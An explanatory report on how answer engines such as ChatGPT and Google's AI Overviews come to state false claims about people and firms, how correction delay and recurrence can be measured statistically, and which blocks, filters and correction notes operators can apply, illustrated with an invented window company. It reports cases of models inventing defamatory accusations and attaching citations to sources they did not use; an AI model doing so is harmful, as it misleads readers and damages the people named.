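# How quickly deployed answer engines can correct a specific false claim

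## What is an answer engine, and where can a false claim sit inside it?

An answer engine is an online service that answers questions in generated text, whereas an ordinary search engine returns a list of links. Examples include OpenAI's ChatGPT, Perplexity, xAI's Grok and Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above Google's ordinary search results. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026) reserves the term for systems that attribute their claims to web pages, but some of these services also answer without searching, and those answers can contain false claims that appear on no web page. The operator is the company that runs an answer engine, and the subject is the person or organisation that a false claim is about.

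*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) cites Google's own figure of more than 2 billion users for AI Overviews alone, so a mistake can reach a very large audience. An answer that wrongly accuses a company of fraud or a person of a crime may be defamatory. In most legal systems, defamation is a false statement of fact, communicated to other people, that damages someone's reputation. How fast an operator can correct such an answer depends on where in the system the claim sits. The system produces an answer in a series of steps, and an error can enter at nearly any of them.

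### One question, step by step

A customer asks an answer engine, "Is Quellmere Windows trustworthy?" Quellmere is an invented company that fits windows in the north of England.

The engine may not search the web. According to OpenAI's help page *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, ChatGPT sometimes starts a search automatically, and the user can also start one manually. Without a search, the answer comes entirely from the model's weights, the numbers it acquires in training. *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* (2025) reports that GPT-4o with search as an optional tool consulted less than one web page per question on average, compared with nine for AI Overviews and 14 for Perplexity's Sonar model.

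If the engine does search, it rarely uses the customer's exact words. ChatGPT typically rewrites the question into one or more targeted queries and may send more after the first results come back. It can also use the customer's approximate location and saved memories, so two customers who ask the same question may set off different searches. Google describes a similar step, "query fan-out", in its guide for website owners. Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, replayed 651 questions about US home internet through OpenAI's programming interface, using a small model (GPT-5.4 nano), and counted about four queries per question. Of those queries, 28% contained a brand that the user had not mentioned. A brand appeared in the queries in 67% of cases if the model recommended it with search off, and in 11% otherwise. These were shopping questions, not accusations, but a bad association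 could affect the queries in the same way. If the model's weights link Quellmere to a scandal, the engine may include it in its searches.

The queries run against a retrieval index, the stored, searchable copy of web pages from which an answer engine draws text. A crawler made that copy earlier, so the index can still contain an accusation that the publisher has since taken down. Quellmere's owner could search for the company's name every morning and never see the page behind the false claim, because answer engines often use pages that an ordinary search doesn't show. In the replay by Chen and Koudas, 97% of the pages that ChatGPT retrieved were missing from Google's top 50 results for the same queries. Xu and colleagues found that nearly 30% of the domains cited in Google's AI Overviews did not appear among the first-page results for the same search. According to Google, AI Overviews also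 work with the Knowledge Graph, a database of people, companies and other entities. A wrong entry there could put an error into an answer even if every web page were right.

A search returns far more text than ends up in the answer. ChatGPT consulted 26 pages per question and cited three, mostly from the top of its ranking. It cited 43.8% of the pages in first place and only 3.5% of those in places 11 to 20. The ranking depends partly on how closely a page matches the queries in meaning and partly on signals that outsiders cannot observe. Matching does not measure truth, so a forum thread titled "Quellmere Windows fraud?" may rank as a better match than a sober correction with a vaguer heading. *Diagnosing and Repairing Citation Failures in Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) treats content extraction, in which software reduces a retrieved page to text that a model can use, as a separate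 stage. Extraction can also lose information, such as the line that made clear which Quellmere the writer meant.

The model then generates the answer from the question, the passages and its weights. Xu and colleagues split 7,491 AI Overviews into 98,020 claims and compared each claim with the pages its Overview cited. The pages contradicted 2.7% of the claims, conflicted with one another on 1.4% and did not address 7.0%. The last figure may be somewhat high because the comparison left out social media pages and could miss text behind a paywall. A claim that the cited pages do not support can also still be true. In 46% of the cases where ChatGPT mentioned a brand that was not in the question, no cited page contained the brand's name.

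Operators also put filters around the model that withhold some answers. Google's 2024 blog post *AI Overviews* describes restrictions on the queries that trigger an Overview, an aim of not showing one for hard news, and a process for removing answers that break content policies. These filters are based on the topic or type of content, so a calmly worded sentence about Quellmere's insolvency would probably pass. Topic limits can also be uneven. Xu and colleagues saw an Overview for only 7.5% of trending queries about politics, but Grossman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, got one for 93.8% of their questions about what a particular US politician was known for. Those questions are much closer to the kind that produces a false claim about a person.

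The operator may store a generated answer and show it again to later users. This cached answer can still contain the false claim after everything used to generate it has been corrected.

The last stage is display, which can make a weak claim look stronger. AI Overviews put link icons beside parts of the text, show three sources by default, and hide the rest of a long answer until the reader clicks "Show more". A hurried customer may see an accusation with a link beside it without reading the qualification further down or noticing that the linked page is about another firm.

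### Three origins of error

The source of a false claim matters more to its subject than the step at which the error entered, because the source determines who can correct it.

Sometimes the false claim is in a source page. Suppose a local news site misreads a court notice and reports that Quellmere Windows became insolvent in March. The engine retrieves the article and summarises it accurately. Grossman and colleagues found a real example. Hours before a boxing match between Jake Paul and Anthony Joshua, an AI Overview stated that Paul had won. It cited several sources, but only one, a Facebook post from a satirical sports account, contained the claim. The publisher can fix this kind of error at its source by correcting the page, though the engine must then pick up the new version. The operator can act without the publisher by excluding the page. Google advises website owners to check their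 own pages for factual errors, but this is little help to the subject of a false claim on someone else's page.

When an engine merges two entities, it is harder to say who is at fault. Imagine that a court convicted the director of Quellmere Glazing, an unrelated firm in Cork, of fraud. An accurate news report covers the conviction, an accurate directory lists Quellmere Windows, and the engine combines them into an answer that says the English company's director is a fraudster. *Beyond Similarity Search* (2026) describes a merger caused by a shared surname. A model had to answer questions about company records by writing database queries. When asked about Monica Lozano, it returned companies including Mondelez and Ternium, which the records linked to Mariano and Santiago Lozano. The query matched on the name because the question supplied nothing else. That was a business system, not a public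 answer engine, but public engines have had the same problem, as in a case involving two publishers before LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich. After a merger, publishers have nothing to correct because their pages are accurate. Quellmere Windows can publish a page explaining that it has no connection with the Cork firm, but the engine may not retrieve it. The engine's operator has to fix the merger itself.

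The model can also make a claim up. An answer might state that a regulator fined Quellmere Windows £80,000 in 2022 for faulty fire doors, when there was no fine and no page mentions one. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) records a much more serious case, in which ChatGPT falsely said that a Norwegian man had killed two of his sons and been sentenced to 21 years in prison. Some developers now test for invented claims like these before release. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes tests in which an open language model almost always rejected the false premise that a private person had been sued, except in the one low-resource language tested, meaning a language with little text available for training. Because an invented claim has no source page to take down, only the operator can correct it in a deployed service, or the model's developer if the operator uses another company's model.

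These categories overlap in practice. Training data includes web pages, so a false article from years ago can leave its claim in the model's weights. The engine may then repeat the claim without citing an article, and the claim would look like the model's invention even though it came from a publisher's mistake.

### What an outsider can find out

A subject who wants to know where the claim came from can start by reading the cited pages. If one of them carries the insolvency story, that page appears to be the source, and if none does, a merger or an invention becomes more likely. But the citations cover only a fraction of what the engine consulted, and a publisher may have changed the page since the crawler copied it. Even a cited page that contains the claim may not be its source, because a model may answer from its weights and then append a plausible citation, as *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026)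 points out. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) measured this in four research models and found that on Wikipedia-based questions, roughly one citation in seven pointed to a source the model had not used.

Someone with programming skills can see a bit more through OpenAI's programming interface, which returns the search queries and the list of retrieved pages as well as the citations. Its results may differ from those of the consumer app, a limitation that Chen and Koudas acknowledge in their own work.

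Another test is to ask the same question with web search off. If the answer still includes the £80,000 fine, the claim is probably stored in the model's weights. If it doesn't, retrieval is the most likely source, although answers vary between runs, so a single reply without the claim proves little. This test can't be run on AI Overviews, which are a core feature that users cannot turn off, according to Google's *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*. Users can switch to a page of plain web links, but that removes the generated answer, leaving no evidence about the model.

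Varying the wording helps most with mergers. If the fraud conviction drops out once the question includes Quellmere's town or company number, the engine had probably confused two firms. But trivial edits change the answers too. Grossman and colleagues edited 200 queries without changing their meaning, such as by replacing "what is" with "what's", and compared the source lists before and after on a scale from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical), with extra weight on the top places. AI Overviews scored 0.49 after an edit and 0.69 when an identical query was run twice, so their sources were unstable even without an edit. Ordinary Google results scored 0.74 after an edit and 0.86 for identical queries. The wording of the Overviews tended to change along with their sources.

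Repeating the question on another day may not separate a lasting cause from a temporary one, because the background variation is even larger here. Two ChatGPT runs on the same day had an overlap of 15% in their cited pages and 2.7% in their search queries, and the cited pages kept changing over the following weeks. If the claim is missing on the later day, the operator may have fixed something, a page may have dropped in the ranking, or that day's queries may have missed it. If the claim comes back word for word, a cached answer is one explanation.

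So an outsider can often make only a reasonable guess about where a false claim came from. AARP's *Your Guide to the New Google Search Results* describes a woman whose husband's phone number appeared in an AI Overview as a police line in Salem. She couldn't find the number anywhere else on the internet, so as far as she could tell, the AI had made it up. She may well be right, but the number could also have come from an obscure page she missed or one that had since disappeared.

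The operator can locate an error much more easily, because it can log the passages that went into an answer. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025) gives a procedure for tracing an error using those passages. If more than half of the passages containing the right answer reached the model and the reply was still wrong, the fault lies in generation. If the search found such passages but the reranker, which sorts and trims search results, removed them, the fault lies in reranking.

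### From notice to finding

The operator has the useful evidence, so Quellmere's owner will usually have to start by sending the operator a notice, a message saying that a specific answer is false. If that fails, the owner can ask a court for an injunction, an order to do something or stop doing something, normally with a penalty for disobedience.

The owner's assertions in the notice or the lawsuit are allegations, which no court has yet accepted. A finding is the court's conclusion about a fact, based on the evidence before it. Even a finding may be provisional, because a court can grant a preliminary injunction on a lower standard of proof than a full trial requires.

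News coverage of false AI answers often fails to distinguish between a false answer and an alleged breach of the law. In the Norwegian case, the digital rights group noyb filed a complaint on the man's behalf with Norway's data protection authority, arguing that the answer was defamatory and breached European rules on the accuracy of personal data. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* reports no decision, so on that record it is still an allegation that OpenAI broke the law by producing the answer, even though the answer was false.

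## When does a false claim count as corrected, and how is the delay measured?

Correction latency is the time from when an operator receives notice of a false claim until the claim has stopped appearing, to a stated level of confidence. The confidence level is necessary because an answer engine can omit a claim from one answer and repeat it in the next.

### From first appearance to verified correction

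Suppose that on 1 March an answer engine starts to describe the director of Quellmere Windows as a convicted fraudster, because it has confused the firm with a similarly named one in Cork. Detection takes until 20 March, when a customer mentions the answer to Quellmere's owner. The owner sends a notice on 22 March. During triage, the operator's staff read the notice, look for the cause and decide what to do, and an engineer makes the change on 26 March. The change then has to propagate to every copy of the index and every cached answer, and the last false answer appears on 2 April. Verification takes until 5 April, because the operator needs to see enough answers without the claim before it can say that the claim has gone.

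Correction latency in this case is 11 days, from 22 March to 2 April, though nobody could have stated that figure before 5 April. An operator that stopped counting at the engineer's change would report four days. The accusation circulated for about a month.

Detection can easily be the longest stage. The subject of a false newspaper article can find it, but an answer engine shows its answer only to the customer who asked. Menczer (2026), in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information*, argues that when AI health advice causes harm, no record exists outside the platform and users have no channel to report it. If the same is true of accusations, a short correction latency may follow months of unreported false answers.

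### What replaces the claim

After a fix, the engine may state the truth, which is that Quellmere Windows has no connection with the convicted director, who ran a different company. It may omit fraud and describe only prices and reviews. It may show no answer at all, which is a form of suppression, where the operator stops an answer or claim from appearing without changing what the system holds. Or it may reword the accusation without removing it, as in "some customers have raised concerns about the director's criminal past". A reader would draw much the same conclusion from that sentence as from the original, so the measured delay should not end there.

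Omission is the hardest of these to interpret, because that day's search may have missed the Cork article. An answer that tells the firms apart is better evidence of a repair, but it also mentions fraud to customers who had never heard the accusation, so Quellmere's owner might well prefer an answer that leaves it out.

Suppression can be quick but incomplete. In January 2026 Google removed AI Overviews for some questions about liver blood tests after the Guardian newspaper reported that the summaries gave normal ranges without allowing for age, sex or ethnicity. According to Android Authority's *Google removes AI Overviews results that gave 'alarming' medical advice* (2026), the removal covered only specific flagged phrases. Storyboard18, a news site, reported that variants such as "lft reference range" could still trigger a summary. Several hours after the Guardian's story, none of the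 variants tested produced a summary, although Google still offered to answer the same questions in AI Mode, its conversational search. An outsider couldn't tell from those tests whether Google had widened the block or the summaries had just not appeared that time.

Blank results don't count toward the recurrence rate, which is the share of relevant answers that still contain the false claim after a fix. If 300 requests produce 280 blanks and 20 clean answers, only those 20 answers are evidence of what the engine will state if the block fails.

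A keyword search is a poor way to score the rest because the correct answer about Quellmere may contain "fraud" and a reworded accusation may omit it. A person has to read the answers for meaning, or a language model has to, with people checking a sample of its verdicts.

### Why one clean answer proves little

If a false claim appears in 30% of answers, an employee of the operator who reads the notice and asks the question once will probably get an answer without it, even if nobody has fixed anything.

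Research on repeated questions mostly concerns products and general knowledge. *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* comes close to Quellmere's problem because it tested yes-or-no questions, the same kind as "Has Quellmere's director been convicted of fraud?" The researchers took questions from real chat logs, put them to five systems, repeated them after five minutes and after 24 hours, and had a language model label each answer as affirmative, negative or mixed. They set the models' randomness to the minimum where the system allowed it, but the label still changed within five minutes for 9% to 27% of questions, depending on the system, and after a day for 10% to 28%. In one case, an AI Overview denied that the Spanish province of Soria borders Navarre and affirmed it five minutes later.

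Waiting a day made little difference there, which suggests that most of the variation comes from the engine rather than from changes on the web. Schulte, Bleeker and Kaufmann (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Don't Measure Once*. They sent 32 consumer questions from the Swiss market to ChatGPT, Gemini, Google AI Mode and Perplexity over about 45 days. From one day to the next, the cited sources overlapped by 34% to 42%, depending on the product category. (Overlap is the number of items two lists share, as a percentage of all the items in either.) Repeats within 24 hours had almost the same overlap, 32% to 43%. The brands named in the text were a little steadier, at 45% to 59% from day to day. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* compared digital fingerprints of the cited pages and found that the pages had mostly stayed the same while the citations varied, which supports the same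 explanation.

*Ask Again* (Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer, 2026), the largest of these experiments, put 200 questions that called for a list to ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity from Germany and the United States, 50 times each, and collected 60,000 answers in four days. Two answers to the same question named a different first item 32% of the time, and the time between the two runs had no effect. ChatGPT's answers differed even when it had used the same search query and cited the same sites. For 14 questions, one engine almost always put first an item that another never listed. Repeating a question on one engine would not reveal these differences, so the absence of a false claim from ChatGPT's answers is weak evidence that Gemini doesn't repeat it. The experiment used anonymous sessions, so it did not measure how much a user's history or saved memories would add to the variation.

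Results can also vary with device and location. Grossman and colleagues found that moving a search from New Jersey to Texas barely changed the sources of AI Overviews, but switching between a phone and a desktop computer lowered their similarity score from 0.69 to 0.53. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues compared Germany with the United States and found a noticeable change for about one question in six on at least one engine.

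The web and the models also change over longer periods. *Characterizing Web Search* repeated its searches after about two months and found that the links in AI Overviews overlapped by 18%, compared with 45% for ordinary Google results, yet the answers covered much the same topics. A false claim could likewise persist while the pages cited for it change. Results may be especially unpredictable for small subjects. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), an audit of AI search on Reddit, found results about smaller communities considerably less reproducible than those about larger ones. These studies did not test small firms, but small firms also have few pages written about them.

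Even without web search, a single test can miss a claim in the model's weights. In *Leak@k*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025) examined models that had undergone "unlearning", extra training meant to remove particular information. When asked for a Polish bus route's new number, the models didn't give it if the software always picked the most likely next word. When the software chose words with some randomness, as deployed services usually do, the right number, 669, appeared among 64 answers. A model trained without the relevant article also produced 669 once in 64 attempts, so guesswork may account for some of this. In the broader tests too, the chance of at least one leak rose sharply as the number of answers grew.

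The Munich court in the two publishers' case likewise considered that a vanished answer may return.

### How many clean answers are enough?

No number of clean answers can prove that the recurrence rate is zero, but a simple calculation shows how high it could still be. Suppose the true rate is p. The chance of getting n clean answers in a row, if the answers are independent, is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate still plausible after a clean run. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons who had seen no complications in a series of operations and were tempted to report zero risk. They gave it for series of more than 30 patients.

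After 300 independent answers without the false claim, the 95% upper bound on the recurrence rate is about 1%, and after 3,000 it is about 0.1%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same arithmetic to safety tests of AI models and gives the exact figures as 299 and 2,995. If people ask about Quellmere 200 times a day, a rate of 1% means two false answers a day, and 0.1% means one every five days.

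Small tests can still give fair evidence that something has changed. If the claim was in 30% of answers before the fix, nine clean answers in a row would happen only about 4% of the time without any change. Eight would happen about 6% of the time, which just misses the usual 5% threshold. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026) reports that Schulte and colleagues proposed seven to eight repeats per question as a starting point for monitoring brands, based on a small set of Swiss queries. That may be enough for marketing, but eight clean answers leave an upper bound of 31% on the recurrence rate. The survey itself recommends measuring until the uncertainty is small enough for the decision.

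A single false answer among 300 raises the upper bound to about 1.6%, and the tester has to report that answer. Discarding failed runs and repeating the test until one has no false answers would make the calculation meaningless, because even a poor fix would eventually pass.

The bound also depends on how many false answers the checker catches. If the person or model checking the answers catches only 90% of false ones, 300 answers with no detected errors support an upper bound of about 1.1% on the error rate. Comparing two imperfect fixes takes far more data. Kaur calculates that an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the error rate from 1% to 0.5% requires about 3,700 questions per system.

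### Why 300 repeats are not 300 tests

Asking "Is Quellmere Windows trustworthy?" 300 times shows how the engine handles that wording. It shows much less about how the engine handles "Has Quellmere's director been in prison?", which may set off different searches and retrieve the Cork article. Repeats of the same question tend to succeed or fail together. In the extreme case, the engine has cached an answer and may return the same stored text all 300 times.

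Statisticians describe this with a design effect, the factor by which grouping shrinks the useful size of a sample:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of answers per wording and ρ measures how alike those answers are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always the same). Take 300 answers made up of 10 wordings repeated 30 times each, with a modest ρ of 0.1. The design effect is 3.9, so the 300 answers carry about as much information as 77 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 1% to nearly 4%. With 60 wordings asked five times each, the same 300 answers are worth about 214, for a bound of 1.4%. Kaur warns that this substitution is only approximate and recommends a statistical model of the grouping itself for formal reports.

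The correlation can be much higher than 0.1. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test of advice on industrial maintenance, has about 45 question variants for each rule. Results for variants of the same rule were so strongly correlated (a ρ of about 0.9) that the test amounted to roughly 130 independent observations. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) points out that at a ρ of 1, each group of questions counts as a single observation.

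A sound test set therefore starts with many different wordings, preferably from real users. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues found that questions written by researchers got more stable answers than those from existing collections, so a set that the operator's staff invent may make the engine look steadier than it is. They also found that topic, language, phrasing and similar features explained only about a fifth of the differences in stability between questions, so it's hard to guess in advance which wording will bring the claim back.

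The set should include leading questions, because a customer who has heard the rumour may ask "How long was the Quellmere director's sentence?" *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) offers a model. It tested chat assistants on 100 claims that fact-checkers had debunked, with the user posing as a fact-checker in some prompts and as a person who believes the claim in others. The leading questions about Quellmere need a separate score. They are good at exposing what remains of a claim, but if most customers ask neutral questions, combining the scores would exaggerate the recurrence rate.

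Leaving out the neutral questions would be worse, because a clean result applies only to the kinds of questions in the test. Kaur shows that such a result can't be used to limit the estimate of errors elsewhere unless the test questions resemble those that people ask. An operator can sample neutral questions from its own logs in proportion to how often people ask them, but an outsider has to guess the proportions.

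The set should also cover several languages, since the invented-lawsuit tests in *Apertus 1.5* went wrong in a single low-resource language. It should include phones and computers, several locations, and answers with web search on and off. The tester should ask before the fix and again on several dates afterwards, because correct answers in April may not last once a new model version arrives in May. An AI Overview may also have changed its wording in the meantime without any correction. Some questions should concern the Cork firm, whose director really was convicted. If that conviction disappears from the answers along with the false claim, the fix has removed accurate information.

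### Counting false answers as well as days

Correction latency doesn't measure how many people saw the false claim. *Building greater transparency and accountability with the Violative View Rate* describes the same problem with removal times for videos that break YouTube's rules. A video can stay up for more than a day and get 100 views, while another gets thousands in the few hours before its removal. YouTube therefore estimates the share of all views that go to rule-breaking videos, which was 0.16% to 0.18% at the end of 2020.

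The equivalent for Quellmere is the total number of false answers after the notice. If there are 200 queries a day and 30% of the answers contain the false claim, that makes 60 false answers a day. Fix A, a filter, takes effect after 2 days but misses some wordings and leaves a recurrence rate of 2%. Fix B separates the two firms in the operator's systems. It takes 10 days and leaves no false answers.

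With fix A, 120 false answers appear in the first two days and four a day after that. With fix B, 600 appear in the first 10 days and none after that.

| Days since notice | False answers with fix A | False answers with fix B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 120 | 120 |
| 10 | 152 | 600 |
| 30 | 232 | 600 |
| 122 | 600 | 600 |
| 365 | 1,572 | 600 |

Fix A produces fewer false answers in total than fix B until about day 122, but by the end of a year it has produced more than two and a half times as many. Its latency still looks better if the operator counts only the days until the filter took effect. By a stricter standard, such as a recurrence rate below 1%, fix A never corrects the claim. A sample of 50 independent answers would contain no false ones 36% of the time, while a sample of 300 would almost certainly contain at least one.

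Which fix allows fewer false answers depends on when people ask. If a news story brings 2,000 queries a day for the first ten days, fix B, the permanent repair, allows 6,000 false answers before it takes effect on day 10. Fix A, the filter, allows 1,520 over the same period. Traffic then returns to 200 queries a day, and fix A's total stays lower for more than three years. The permanent repair does better when queries arrive steadily, such as from customers checking the firm before they pay a deposit. The operator can also apply the filter on day 2 and the repair on day 10, which at a steady 200 queries a day stops the total at 152.

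## What can an operator block or override within hours?

An operator can suppress or override a false claim without first finding its source. It can block a name, turn off generated answers for certain queries, give the model a standing instruction, check draft answers against a list of known false claims, or supply a correction whenever the subject comes up. These measures don't require retraining the model or recrawling the web, so in principle they can take effect within hours of the operator's decision to use them. But the false claim remains in the web page, index or model weights, and can reappear in any answer the measures miss.

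### Blocking a name

A name block stops any answer that contains a listed name. It applies regardless of what the answer says about the person, so nobody has to judge whether a claim is true.

ChatGPT users discovered such a block in November 2024. On the 26th, people on Reddit began asking why ChatGPT couldn't output the name "David Mayer". According to The Wall Street Journal's *The Mystery of Why ChatGPT Couldn’t Say the Name ‘David Mayer’* (2024), it stopped partway through its answer, deleted the text and showed the message "I'm unable to produce a response." Users soon found five more names that had the same effect: Brian Hood, an Australian mayor; Jonathan Turley and Jonathan Zittrain, American law professors; David Faber, an American television news anchor; and Guido Scorza, an Italian data protection lawyer.

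Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) attributed the errors to a hard-coded filter on the model's output and suggested the filter began with Hood. ChatGPT had named him as one of the guilty parties in a bribery case, but his lawyers said he had reported the bribes (Fortune, 2023). Hood gave OpenAI 28 days to respond, and within that time, in April 2023, it agreed to filter out the false statements. ChatGPT had also invented a sexual harassment allegation against Turley.

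The reasons for blocking the other names are less clear. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* links the block on Scorza's name to his public account of how to make OpenAI delete personal data. Techdirt found no explanation for Faber's, and Zittrain said he had never asked for a block. Techdirt dismissed Ars Technica's explanation as speculation. Ars Technica found that the name of Mark Walters, who had sued OpenAI for defamation, caused no error, so a complaint evidently didn't always lead to a block.

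OpenAI first said that ChatGPT might withhold information about people "to protect their privacy", and later that one of its tools had flagged Mayer's name by mistake. The name worked again by Monday 2 December, six days after the Reddit discussion began, but OpenAI did not disclose when the block had started. Blocks on the other names lasted longer. In mid-December, Turley (2024) wrote in *Ghosted by ChatGPT* that ChatGPT had refused his name for more than a year and that OpenAI had never contacted him.

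A block on a name affects everyone who shares it. The New York Times' *Why Wouldn’t ChatGPT Say This Dead Professor’s Name?* (2024) describes David Mayer, a theatre professor in Manchester who died in 2023. A Chechen rebel on a terrorism watch list had used his name as an alias, and in his last years the professor's travel was disrupted and his payments were frozen. OpenAI would not say whether his case was related to ChatGPT's block on the name. Ars Technica pointed out that a teacher with a pupil called David Mayer couldn't have used ChatGPT to sort a class list.

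Blocking Quellmere's full name would remove the fraud accusation, but also answers about the company's prices, reviews and opening hours. Blocking "Quellmere" alone would also remove answers about the firm in Cork. Either block might miss some products. The 2024 filter did not apply to OpenAI's API, so other companies' services built on the same models could still have produced the false claims.

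### Switching off the answer for a query

A search company can withhold the generated summary for chosen queries and leave the ordinary results in place, as Google did in January 2026 for some questions about liver blood tests. This does less unintended harm than a name block because people can still find information about the subject, though they can also still find any false article about it.

An operator can block queries that contain listed phrases, which is quick but covers only the wordings somebody thought of. It can also use software that recognises a query's topic, which covers more wordings but also removes more harmless summaries. Suppose the operator blocks 80% of the 200 queries a day about Quellmere, and 30% of answers contain the accusation. The engine still answers 40 queries a day. The number of false answers falls from 60 to 12, but the recurrence rate among the remaining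 answers is still 30%.

Operators have disclosed little about either kind of block. OpenAI told The New York Times that it did not comment on individual cases. Much of what is public about its practice since then comes from complainants. For example, heise's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer* includes noyb's account that OpenAI had said it could block certain prompts but not correct a person's data. The extent of Google's liver-test block was also hard to determine from outside the company.

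### Giving the model a standing instruction

A standing instruction is text that the operator places ahead of every conversation. It could state that Quellmere Windows has no connection with the convicted director in Cork. The operator can change it as easily as any other text, but this approach can't handle thousands of subjects because the model receives every such statement even in conversations about recipes or tax returns. A general instruction, such as one to check sources before accusing anyone, avoids that limit but affects far more than accusations.

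*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) shows how much an instruction can change a model's answers. Five models received factual questions, each with a sentence giving a wrong answer. When the instruction told them to rely only on the supplied text, they followed it almost every time. When it told them to use their own knowledge and warned that the text might contain errors, GPT-5.5 followed the text 6% of the time and DeepSeek V3 did so 71% of the time.

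An instruction to be careful can make a model accept more false claims. In *FutureBench*, Lai and Huang (2026) gave models short news-style passages, some true and some false, and compared two instructions. One let the model weigh the passage against its own knowledge. The other told it to check whether the passage was trustworthy, then answer from the passage or decline. On events that predated the models' training cut-offs, the second instruction raised the share of false passages that GPT-5.1 accepted from 43% to 75%. Its accuracy with true passages fell from 92.3% to 62.5%, almost entirely because it declined to answer. Lai and Huang attribute the rise in accepted false passages mainly to the instruction giving priority to the passage.

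Warning that passages might be misleading and instructing the model to prefer its own knowledge worked better on those events. All five models tested accepted fewer false passages, and their accuracy with true ones changed by less than a point. But on events too recent to be in o4-mini's training data, the warning only lowered its acceptance of false passages from 82% to 75%, because the model had no knowledge of its own to use. A model probably has similarly little knowledge of a small window firm. And if the invented £80,000 fine is in the model's weights, telling it to prefer its own knowledge makes matters worse.

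### Checking drafts against a register of false claims

A claim-level register lists specific false claims instead of names or queries. Each entry needs five fields, shown here for the false claim about Quellmere's director.

| Field | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Subject identifier | Quellmere Windows, with its company number and other trading names | Separates the firm from its namesakes |
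| False proposition | The director of Quellmere Windows is a convicted fraudster | Defines what the filter should stop |
| Correct statement | The convicted director ran Quellmere Glazing in Cork, an unrelated company | Provides a replacement |
| Evidence | The court record and both firms' company records | Lets a reviewer confirm the entry |
| Expiry date | One year from entry, or earlier if the director changes | Forces someone to check the entry again |

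Without the evidence field, a convicted fraudster could send a notice and have accurate answers about the conviction suppressed. The expiry date matters because a false statement can become true. If Quellmere hires a new director next year who has a conviction, an old entry that never expired would block accurate answers.

Before an answer appears, the filter looks for registered subjects in the draft, extracts the claims about them and compares each claim with the register. If a claim matches an entry, the filter can delete the sentence, insert the correct statement, request a new draft or withhold the answer. This delays the answer, because the filter has to check at least a complete sentence before the reader sees it. The alternative is to delete text that the reader has already started reading, as ChatGPT did with David Mayer's name.

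In *Knowledge-Aware Self-Correction in Language Models via Structured Memory Graphs*, Saha (2025) built a very small filter that compared the output of DistilGPT-2, an old and weak model, with a list of facts, each stored as a subject, a relation and a value. The model made seven false statements in response to 20 prompts, and the filter replaced all seven, in under half a second on average. It also flagged a correct sentence because the list contained "New York City" and the model had written "NYC". When Saha removed entries from the list, the matching errors went through unchanged, so a filter like this does not protect against a falsehood that nobody has reported.

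A filter that catches reworded accusations would probably use a language model, which may have learned the same falsehood. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested how accurately 13 models mark answers against a supplied reference when it contradicts what they have learned. On science questions, replacing the original references with randomly chosen ones reduced GPT-4o's marking accuracy from 98.5% to 49.8%, but GPT-5's only from 97.6% to 95.3%. More detailed instructions did not solve the problem. Well-known science facts are a harsh test, since a model is unlikely to have learned claims about a window company as firmly. An operator should still test the filter on falsehoods that its own model repeats.

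Even an accurate checker stops many sound answers if false ones are rare. Suppose that an engine gives 1,000,000 answers a day about registered subjects and that 1,000 of them repeat a registered falsehood. The checker catches 95% of the false answers and wrongly flags 0.5% of the others:

false answers stopped = 0.95 × 1,000 = 950

sound answers stopped = 0.005 × 999,000 = 4,995

The filter stops 5,945 answers, 84% of which are sound, and lets 50 false answers through. A name block on the same subjects would stop every false answer, but it would also stop all 999,000 sound ones.

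Whether 4,995 false alarms a day are acceptable depends on what happens to the flagged answers. If the filter withholds them, thousands of people get no answer. If it triggers a new draft, most of those people may only wait a little longer. The operator could also send flagged answers to a second, slower checker. If that checker confirms 95% of the real falsehoods and clears 90% of the false alarms, the system stops about 902 false answers and 500 sound ones. The share of sound answers among those stopped falls to 36%, but the number of false answers that get through rises from 50 to about 98. This assumes the two checkers make unrelated mistakes, which is optimistic if both are similar language models.

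The result also depends heavily on how common the falsehood is. When 60 of Quellmere's 200 daily answers contain the accusation, the same single checker stops 57 false answers and, on average, less than one sound answer. A filter therefore does the least damage while a claim is actively circulating. Once the claim is rare, nearly every answer the filter stops may be sound, which is another reason for entries to expire.

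### Supplying a correction note

A correction note uses the same register entry before the model writes anything. When a question mentions Quellmere, the engine adds the correct statement to the model's input, alongside any retrieved pages. Unlike a memory module built into a model, the note is plain text that an employee can read, edit or delete. The note does not change the weights or the index, and it has no effect if the engine fails to recognise the subject.

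The model may also keep to what it has learned. In the main part of Jeripity Venkata's experiment, the models answered 450 questions, mostly about creative works such as films. When given a single sentence contradicting the learned answer, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed it 99% of the time and GPT-5.5 98%. If the model had already given its own answer earlier in the conversation, those rates fell to 85% and 84%. In that case, the rates were about 95% for obscure subjects and 71% to 72% for well-known ones. DeepSeek V3 switched to the supplied answer only 53% of the time, although about a quarter of its replies gave neither answer. *LMEnt* (2025), a study of what models learn at different stages of training, similarly reports that supplied text overrode a fact most easily when the model only weakly associated the subject with the original answer.

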